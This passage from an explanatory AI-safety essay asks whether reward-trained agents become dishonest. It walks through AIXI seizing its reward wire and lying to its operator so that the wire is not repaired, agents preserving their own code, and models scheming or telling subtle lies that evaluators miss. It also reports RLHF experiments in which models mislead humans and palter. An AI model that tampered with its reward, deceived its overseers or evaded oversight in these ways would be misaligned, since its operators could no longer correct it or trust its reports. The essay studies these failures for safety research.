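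Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a judge, a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues regard this restriction as a general requirement for debate, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

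### Flaws that nobody can locate

The complexity result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, whereas the original scheme examined only one branch.

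Without a complete argument, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where no one can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two enormous primes. Bob can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of her claims must be false, but to say which, Bob would have to factor the number, a problem so hard that a widely used encryption system relies on it for security. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen in experiments.

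In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now only assigns each claim a probability. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns reward in proportion to his error if she has the direction right, and loses reward if she has it wrong. Human judgement settles the claim in the last round.

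Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level down, his estimate is off by only 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An honest prover that can answer every smaller question correctly has an expected payoff of at least

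$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator. For every prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that holds its expected payoff to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the estimator's computing budget allows. If $\eta$ is negligible, a prover that is right half the time can earn only about half of what an honest one is sure to get.

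The parameter $\rho$ measures an argument's fragility. If each smaller claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning the conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong has a $\rho$ of 100. If every argument for a true answer is too fragile, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety.

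With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/256, or about 0.004, and $\eta$ has to be well below that. The compute the estimator needs grows with $1/\eta^2$ and with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each level. The second factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

A further theorem covers training that reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds to the prover's strategy. The prover's answers are then correct with probability above $1-5\epsilon$, provided that each condition on the argument fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. For 95% accuracy with the same $\rho$ and $d$, each condition could fail on only about four questions in 100,000. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability differently. Three of the authors found and corrected the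 mistake.

All of these protocols rely on the judge's final decision. They reduce a large question to a small one that the judge can probably answer. This helps, but predictable mistakes on the small questions still favour the debater who exploits them. The guarantees also don't carry over easily to AIXI. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, and no machine could match AIXI's. If both debaters were AIXIs, neither would have the other among its hypotheses.

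Debate also depends on the rewards really being zero-sum. Two debaters competing for a fixed reward would have no reason to cooperate, but if they could gain control of the mechanism that assigns rewards, each could take the full amount.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse what an agent like AIXI would do with such access. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. With each action, the agent can send the box a program, which the box uses to rewrite the next observation and reward before the agent receives them. The box stands for any real-world shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards. A short article called *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

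AIXI would program the box to output the maximum reward in every cycle. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to the box being real and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per cycle without using it. Ring and Orseau compare two extremes. At worst, trying to use a box that doesn't exist brings no reward, so using it is worth at least $p$. At best, an agent that leaves the box alone gets the full reward if there is no box, so abstaining is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

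$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

That threshold is about 67% if AIXI earns 0.5 per cycle by doing its job, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. In practice AIXI would probably try the box much earlier, because it would rarely lose everything if the attempt failed.

Ring and Orseau compare AIXI with agents that have other goals. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular outcome would program the box to display it. One whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly would make the box output something easy to predict. Both would stop receiving accurate information about the real world. AIXI would overwrite only the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it could still know that the pump was faulty, but it would have no reason to care whether the operator knew.

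Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible would avoid using the box constantly, since inputs it made up itself would teach it nothing about the outside world. That doesn't make it honest, because it would choose its reports for what it could learn from the responses, and a shocking falsehood might produce more interesting reactions than the truth.

Ring and Orseau then make the agent vulnerable by letting the environment rewrite its code. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best policy for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code. The box guarantees full reward for as long as the agent survives to use it, so the agent only has to survive. They present this as an argument rather than a rigorous theorem, and it covers an agent that already knows its environment.

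### What past rewards cannot settle

The delusion box is hypothetical, but *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the same problem could arise from ordinary experience. If people send an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. Every reward it has received is consistent with both interpretations.

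For AIXI, the interpretations are programs. In some, the reward is high when the operator is satisfied, and in others it is high when a high number travels down a particular wire. These programs predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the wire, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights, and AIXI can tell them apart only by interfering.

Suppose AIXI earns 0.8 per cycle, looks 1,000 cycles ahead and assigns a 1% chance to the wire's signal determining its reward. If it tests this by setting the wire to 1 for one cycle and nothing happens, it loses 0.8. If the test works, AIXI can leave the wire at 1 and gain 0.2 in every cycle, or 200 in total. The expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is about 0.8, so AIXI runs the test. In a physical machine the test would succeed, because the reward is whatever comes down the wire.

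The argument depends on three further conditions, each open to objection. First, AIXI must give the wire hypothesis a reasonable weight. A simplicity prior might well do so, since "the reward is this number" is easier to specify than everything the operator wants, but nobody has calculated the weights. Second, testing the hypothesis must put little reward at risk. If the operator would respond to a failed attempt by cutting off all reward, trying is worth 1,000 times the probability of success and abstaining is worth 800, so AIXI would need to be more than 80% confident of success. Third, interference must be possible. An isolated reward channel might prevent it, but the isolation would have to withstand an agent with an enormous range of possible actions, some of them involving people.

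AIXI would very plausibly take over its reward eventually if it had a fairly ordinary prior and could reach the wire. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) states that AIXI "would eventually seek arbitrary power in the world" to intervene in its reward, and that this follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximise reward. But this is not a theorem about every version of AIXI, because an AIXI with one of Leike and Hutter's punishing priors may never touch the wire.

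In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen also discussed whether trained models really optimise reward, a question that doesn't arise for AIXI.

### Reports from an agent that controls its reward

Once AIXI controls its reward, accurate reports no longer bring it more reward. Its reports then matter to it only if they affect whether it keeps that control.

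Suppose AIXI has set the wire to 1, with 1,000 cycles to go, and the operator asks whether anyone has altered the wire. If AIXI displays "yes", he repairs it and AIXI goes back to earning 0.8 per cycle, for a total of 800. If it displays "no", there is a 5% chance that he checks anyway and makes the same repair. The expected total is then

$$0.95 \times 1000 + 0.05 \times 800 = 990$$

so AIXI displays "no". Fines can't change this while AIXI sets the reward itself, because a fine is only a lower number on a wire that AIXI controls. The operator can still deter the lie if he is able to retake the wire. If he checked with a probability above 20% and cut off all reward after finding a lie, honesty would be worth more. But AIXI would then also gain from making the wire harder to retake.

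AIXI might remain accurate on other subjects. If the operator asks about the weather every morning and would investigate after a run of bad forecasts, AIXI has a reason to forecast well. Its answers on everything he can check might even become more accurate, since it no longer needs to please him to earn each day's reward and would avoid making him suspicious.

AIXI would also be honest for strategic reasons before taking control. An agent that needs the operator's trust to get near the wire that carries its reward will answer truthfully as long as that brings it closer. During this period, an observer couldn't tell from its answers whether it valued honesty.

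### An agent in a sealed room

A designer could remove the incentive to seize the reward by making sure the agent gains nothing from acting on the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI that works in episodes. Its computer is in a sealed room with an operator, who makes requests and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, so anything it could cause outside the room would happen too late to affect that reward.

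The room alone isn't enough, because BoMAI plans with a learned model, which could be wrong about where rewards come from. The model might fit every past episode and still imply that events outside the room affect the present reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises models for the memory they need. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this defect needs more memory than a correct one, because it has to represent more of the world. Given that assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

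Cohen and colleagues have only modest evidence for the assumption. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They offer only informal arguments for the period before BoMAI has learned a good model. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. BoMAI can also hand control to a human mentor when it expects to learn from him, and they prove that it eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

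None of this makes BoMAI honest. Cohen and colleagues point out that it has an incentive to give the operator a convincing answer, which will be correct only to the extent that he can recognise a correct one. Within the room, it behaves like the evaluation simulator, or like a persuader if it can change his mind.

They consider this failure less dangerous because people can learn from it. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can return with the next one and ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against it. If BoMAI persuaded the operator on Monday that the pump was sound, and on Tuesday he rewards it for finding mistakes in Monday's report, its short horizon gives it no reason to protect the earlier lie. AIXI might protect the lie, since its horizon could cover both days and much of what follows.

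The reassurance holds only if people discover the faults before they cause serious harm. BoMAI wouldn't care if an operator built a bridge from a convincing but defective design. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. They reply that it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing.

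The same short horizon also limits what the operator can reward. He has to judge the bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. Longer episodes would let him wait and see whether it stands, but then BoMAI's reward would depend on events outside the room, and BoMAI would again have a reason to influence them.

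## Whether the argument carries over to trained models

AIXI picks the report with the highest expected reward because its formula defines it that way, but developers don't write such a formula into a language model. They start with a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and first adjust these so that the network predicts human-written text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the network produces answers, a person or an automatic check gives each one a reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

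The reward goes to the training algorithm, and the network may never receive it. Suppose a model learned to say that every pump is in good condition because that answer earned reward. It might have learned to seek reward, but it might equally have learned to predict the operator's opinion, or just to give reassuring answers about pumps.

### A lie that training rarely tries

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, move the parameters in the direction that raises average reward. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, an honest one and a lie. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the lie:

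$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

If the lie earns $r_L$ and the honest answer earns $r_H$, the average reward is $p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_H$. Raising $\theta$ slightly raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the push towards lying is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_L - r_H)$$

If a lie earns 0.5 more reward than the honest answer, the push toward lying is 0.125 when the model already lies half the time, about 0.005 when it lies 1% of the time, and 0.0000005 when it lies once in a million answers. The push includes the factor $p$ because the algorithm can reinforce a lie only when the model tells one.

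If each update moves $\theta$ by exactly this push, a model that starts with a 1% chance of lying needs about 220 updates to reach 50%. One that starts with a one-in-a-million chance needs about two million. In practice, its chance of lying might never start to rise, because real training estimates the push from sampled answers, and 100,000 samples would have only about a 10% chance of containing a lie.

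AIXI has no such inertia. If it expects a reward of 0.5 from honesty and 0.501 from lying, it lies in the next cycle, even if it has never lied before. When lying would earn more, AIXI would stay honest only if it underestimated the reward for lying.

The same factor can keep a model dishonest. If a model lies 99% of the time, training pushes it only weakly towards honesty, even if honesty now earns more reward. The example also leaves out how behaviour spreads from one question to another. A real network uses the same parameters for many questions, so rewarding it for flattering people about their poems could make it flatter them about their business plans, even if business plans never came up in training.

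### Other differences from AIXI

A trained model's first habits come from human text. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a "persona selection model", in which a language model can simulate a vast range of characters and the assistant people talk to is one of them. If that is right, the assistant's honesty depends partly on which character training brings out, and human writing contains many characters who tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen thinks many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

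Training episodes are also often short. If its horizon covered both days, AIXI would give a bad forecast tonight to get an easier question tomorrow. An algorithm that rewards each forecast separately never credits tonight's forecast with tomorrow's reward. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, thinks this limits long-term power-seeking in current models without necessarily eliminating it. He also thinks developers may give up this protection to get more capable systems.

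Developers can directly train a model to be honest, for example by training it to imitate honest answers. AIXI would treat such examples as more observations and would copy them only if it expected copying to bring reward. Training on the same examples changes the parameters that produce a model's answers, so the model may stay honest even when honesty brings no reward. Unlike AIXI, a trained model could therefore have something like an intrinsic incentive to be honest.

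A language model writes an answer piece by piece, perhaps after some reasoning, and considers few of the possible outputs. Developers also usually limit how far reinforcement learning from human ratings can change the model's parameters. Byrnes notes that without this limit the model would exploit flaws in the reward and might output "bean bean bean".

These differences make it less likely that a trained model will lie whenever lying would earn more reward. They protect less against lies that the model already tells fairly often. In the two-answer example, a model that starts with a 10% chance of lying reaches 50% after about 27 updates.

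### Whether models come to aim at reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against treating trained models as reward maximisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main goal is reward.

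Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has reinforced its interest in rubbish and not in the button.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but didn't make this their main aim.

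Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. A person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine if the reward were high enough. Real people can avoid the drug because they foresee what it would do to them. Turner agrees that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximiser, but he doesn't know of any real system that approaches AIXI as training improves it.

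In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to select for pursuing reward over time. He argued that incomplete exploration could plausibly teach an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice.

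Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may go together early in training, so an agent could come to value either or both. If it came to value the task and understood its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change its values. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward departs from the task only in rare, extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes the reward button. He found it less plausible if small discrepancies are everywhere, because an agent trained on human ratings can then almost always get slightly more reward by predicting what the rater will like. Byrnes replied that training doesn't always produce the policy with slightly higher reward, since other features of training can favour a different one.

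Finnveden's second case is more relevant to honesty, because evaluators often make small mistakes. But Christiano's argument also depends on the model reasoning about reward often enough for training to reinforce that reasoning. Turner originally doubted this would happen early in training. He has since conceded that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce such reasoning. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimiser without some special push.

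The disagreement also depends on the algorithm. In 2023, Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. It also asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. *Two notions of a goal* separates learning from acting. Once training ends, a model only acts, but reward can still change the habits of a model that keeps learning.

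In the interview on Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen describes a different kind of reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then picks actions to maximise them. Turner's objection doesn't apply to such a program. Cohen recommends this approach for long-term goals where imitating humans isn't enough, and planning also helps most with these tasks.

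This supports Cohen's view that sufficiently advanced agents will plan for reward, but it doesn't show that training will build such a planner inside a network. Cohen says that someone who teaches a dog tricks doesn't control the program running inside the dog. The dog may still plan ahead, for example by going to the room where it expects a treat.

A model can be dishonest even if Turner is right. If training has given it the goal of pleasing the operator, it would tell him the pump is sound even without a reward, and it would have no reason to seize the wire that carries the reward. Turner's argument therefore counts against the takeover that Cohen and Hutter predict, but does much less to rule out an evaluation simulator.

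### Training that rewards undetected lies

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training favours models that deceive people where evaluators make mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) develops this concern for highly capable models trained on human ratings. Raters can reward only what looks good to them. For example, a simulated claw once earned reward by hovering between the camera and a ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball.

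Such errors become easier to exploit as a model gains what Cotra calls situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. A model that knows what its supervisors look for could behave well most of the time and misbehave only where it predicts nobody will notice. It could also learn which lies researchers can detect by inspecting its internals, and tell only the others. Ngo and colleagues warn that supervisors who punish the lies they find will struggle to tell whether the model has become more honest or just lies more subtly. They call their reasoning "pre-formal", meaning that it concerns behaviour that researchers have not yet clearly observed or formalised.

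Byrnes argues that this problem affects almost all rewards in current use, because they depend only on what a model visibly does. He calls such rewards "behaviorist". A penalty for lying then works in practice as a penalty for getting caught lying. Because some lies succeed, training rewards "be honest" inconsistently, but it consistently rewards "be honest unless you can get away with lying". He expects this to produce agents that scheme, meaning they pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or do serious harm.

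An extension of the two-answer example shows how this could happen. Suppose honesty earns 0.2, an undetected lie earns 1 and a detected lie costs 3. The evaluator catches 90% of clumsy lies and 10% of subtle ones, so a clumsy lie earns $-2.6$ on average and a subtle one earns 0.6. The model begins with 90% honest answers, 9% clumsy lies and 1% subtle lies. If each answer has its own parameter, the push on it is its probability times the gap between its reward and the model's average reward:

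| Answer | Starting probability | Average reward | First push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 0.2 | +0.223 |
| Clumsy lie | 9% | −2.6 | −0.230 |
| Subtle lie | 1% | 0.6 | +0.006 |

At first, the penalties mainly make the model more honest. Once clumsy lies have nearly disappeared, training slowly pushes the model towards subtle lies, which still earn 0.4 more than honesty. How long this takes depends on how often the model still tells subtle lies. AIXI would choose the subtle lie as soon as it could predict these rewards.

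Developers could set traps in which the model seems able to lie undetected but isn't. Byrnes doubts that this would remove the desire to lie. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes would still leave if a riot opened the front gate. Similarly, he expects the model to learn which opportunities are traps. The analogy assumes that the model already wants to lie, as the prisoner already wants to escape. A model whose honesty comes from human text might have no such desire.

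Byrnes also considers whether training would favor plain honesty because it is a simpler rule. He answers that game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue. Christiano suggests that the reward could come from an evaluator that becomes more capable along with the model. Byrnes accepts that this might limit how far the model drifts towards scheming, but he expects any evaluator to miss some lies.

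He doesn't claim the argument is conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the best strategy. After comments from Rohin Shah, he also put less weight on the idea that training leads smoothly from minor omissions to serious scheming. His argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. In 2025 he thought language models still got most of their ability from text, and he agreed that training on human ratings hadn't made them scheme in this way. He was less confident about reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, which had already produced models that lied and cheated.

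### Motivations that produce the same answers

In Mallen's behavioural selection model, these rival predictions are cases of one principle, that a motivation gains influence when it leads to behaviour that causes training or developers to keep it. To predict what training will produce, Mallen asks which motivations would lead to such behaviour and how likely each was to arise.

A model that always gives the operator the answers he will reward might be seeking reward. It might instead want something it can get only if it is deployed, such as more paperclips in the distant future, and give rewarded answers so that developers don't change it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower habits, perhaps one for pleasing this kind of operator and another for passing automatic tests. Under a simple model of training, a model with any of these motivations can earn the maximum reward. A model that just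 tries to be honest earns less whenever the evaluator makes a mistake.

Mallen leaves open whether honest motivations will survive training, because training doesn't optimise perfectly and the starting point matters. There are far more long-term goals that would lead a model to give rewarded answers than there are forms of reward-seeking, which favours scheming. Habits take less computation than reasoning about deployment, which favours a patchwork. But a patchwork does worse on unfamiliar tasks, where a model that knows which answers will be rewarded could give them immediately. Varied training therefore strengthens general motives, while training with only a few kinds of reward could leave the patchwork in place.

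Developers also test models and retrain those that behave badly. In one test, they credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that aims only for its current reward accepts, which reveals its aim, even if it predicts that developers will then retrain it. A model that aims to keep its influence after deployment refuses. An AIXI with a long horizon might also refuse if accepting would lose it more reward later than it gained.

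In the discussion under Mallen's post, one commenter objected that developers shape motivations mainly through natural text, not abstract reward. The reply was that this is partly true, but that much of the training meant to make models behave well uses reinforcement learning, and that the behavioral selection model covers any process that selects behaviour. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen concedes a more serious omission, that an AI's motivations may change when it reflects on them.

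Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect grading describes a similar ambiguity, in which agents that earn the same reward in training can differ afterwards. *From personas to intentions* argues that researchers can't tell a model's possible motives apart just by observing more of its ordinary behaviour, and that they also need to examine its internals and create situations in which those motives conflict.

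### Universal agents that plan less

Researchers have also asked how much of AIXI's behaviour depends on its exhaustive planning. AIXI evaluates each report by assuming that it will make the best possible choice in every later cycle. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, which instead predicts its own later choices from its past ones. It chooses

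$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $\xi$ is a mixture of possible environments, as in AIXI, and $\zeta$ is a mixture of possible policies, weighted by how well each has predicted the agent's own actions.

Suppose Self-AIXI has always reported faults honestly. At first it predicts that it will stay honest, and it checks only whether lying now would bring more reward. If so, it lies, and that choice becomes evidence about its future actions. Many small improvements of this kind can replace a complete plan.

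Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but their proof relies on a condition they only conjecture. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call the original assumptions unjustified. They repair the result by making Self-AIXI choose a random action with a small fixed probability. The revised agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible expected reward, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random.

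Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the total future reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can also come as close as desired to the best expected reward if its hypotheses include the correct prediction, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour.

So both agents still converge on nearly reward-maximising behaviour, and neither gives any weight to truth. If the operator gives more reward for "sound" and AIQI acts randomly 2% of the time, it will eventually display "sound" in about 99% of cycles, whatever the state of the pump. Its guarantee does allow it to keep making an honest report if doing so loses less reward than the guarantee's margin. Random actions can also help AIQI discover when honesty earns more reward, as they would for an AIXI with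 a bad prior.

AIQI can behave differently from AIXI when it learns from another agent's actions. Suppose a lie earns a reward of 0 today and 1 tomorrow if the liar sticks to it, while honesty earns 0.2 each day. AIQI learns from the records of a clerk who sometimes lies but always confesses the next day and gets nothing. In these records, lying earns 0 over the two days and honesty earns 0.4, so AIQI prefers honesty. An AIXI that understood the rewards would plan to lie on both days and expect 1. Once AIQI acts for itself and explores for long enough, it can learn that lying on both days earns more than honesty.

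These theorems answer part of Turner's doubt about AIXI, because they describe agents that approach AIXI's level of reward without its exhaustive planning. But Kim and Lee's guarantees require an agent to keep trying every action forever, and Turner says real systems won't explore that way. A language model has so many possible answers that it will never try most of them. Both agents also calculate expected reward before they act, which a network trained by policy gradients may not do.

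## What experiments on language models show

Experiments can test whether rewarding approval makes a language model's answers less honest, though they can't easily reveal what a trained model aims at. Researchers have run these tests mostly on small models, training them on rewards that a false answer can earn and comparing their answers before and after.

### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known answers that people would struggle to check in the time they had. In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B was given a passage of several thousand words, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem.

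The rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, which are networks trained to predict what people will approve of. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For the programming task, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs and found that people wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. Each problem came with about 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest.

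After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
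| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments consistently supported a single answer and included more convincing invented evidence, in one case a passage full of economic statistics that an evaluator found persuasive. The programs became harder to read. One of them passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the earlier model's program for the same problem typically failed the evaluator's first test but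 passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the change, because further training alone didn't have the same effect. The result also fits the prediction that an agent rewarded for approval will learn to persuade. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models wanted approval or had just picked up habits that earn it.

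In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where an honest answer may disappoint the listener. An AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. Training rewarded the assistant for immediate customer satisfaction, which tends to be highest if the cheapest product seems to have the feature the customer wants.

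Liang and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about that feature. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or omitted the entry. The researchers then counted how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
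| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the table supported about 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards. It would support 33% if the assistant made the claim every time, so a customer could learn very little from the trained assistant. In the cheap-talk model, a listener who understood this would stop paying attention. The assistant didn't risk losing reward this way, because its reward didn't depend on what customers found out later.

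More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies got the top satisfaction rating. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out the high risk. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each rhetorical habit reduced the value customers got from their purchases. Paltering did almost twice as much damage after training as before and had become the most harmful of the four habits they measured, but an operator who penalized only false statements would not penalize it.

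The effects were smaller in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, where the four habits became about 8% to 10% more frequent, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The labels are also somewhat subjective. Another language model assigned them, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another. Liang and colleagues also compared the model before and after training, so they can't separate the effect of this reward from that of extra training as well as Wen and colleagues could.

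### Sales, votes and attention

Companies and campaigns may also train models on what audiences choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

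For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different personalities, each of whom chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought about both messages.

As in the two-answer example, this kind of training can reinforce a false claim only if the model has made one.

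El and Zou measured the harm by having GPT-4o compare each message with the text it was based on. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained misrepresentation in the sales task, or disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Before training | After imitating the preferred messages | After also predicting the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
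| Sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, although audiences preferred them to its earlier posts.

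In these results, more falsehoods don't always come with more sales. After the first kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 57% more often but won only 50.08% of comparisons with the old pitches, so its sales barely rose. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama's training. The version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9% in sales.

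The counts suggest that the models learned more than which messages had won. Picking one post from each pair can at most double the share of posts with disinformation, and only if the false post wins every time. Qwen's 1.66% is about 17 of 1,024 posts, so perfect imitation of the winners would give at most about 34. After the second kind of training, there were about 49. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the counts are small, but training could also have taught Qwen a broader habit, such as adding dramatic detail, that produces new false claims. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model inflated the number of deaths reported in an article.

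The simulated audience was a reasonable stand-in for people in at least one case. When El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Researchers could test how much of the harm comes from the audience's preferences by comparing these models with one trained on randomly chosen messages. If that model's false claims increased as much, the audience's preferences wouldn't explain the increase.

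### Whether the models knew better

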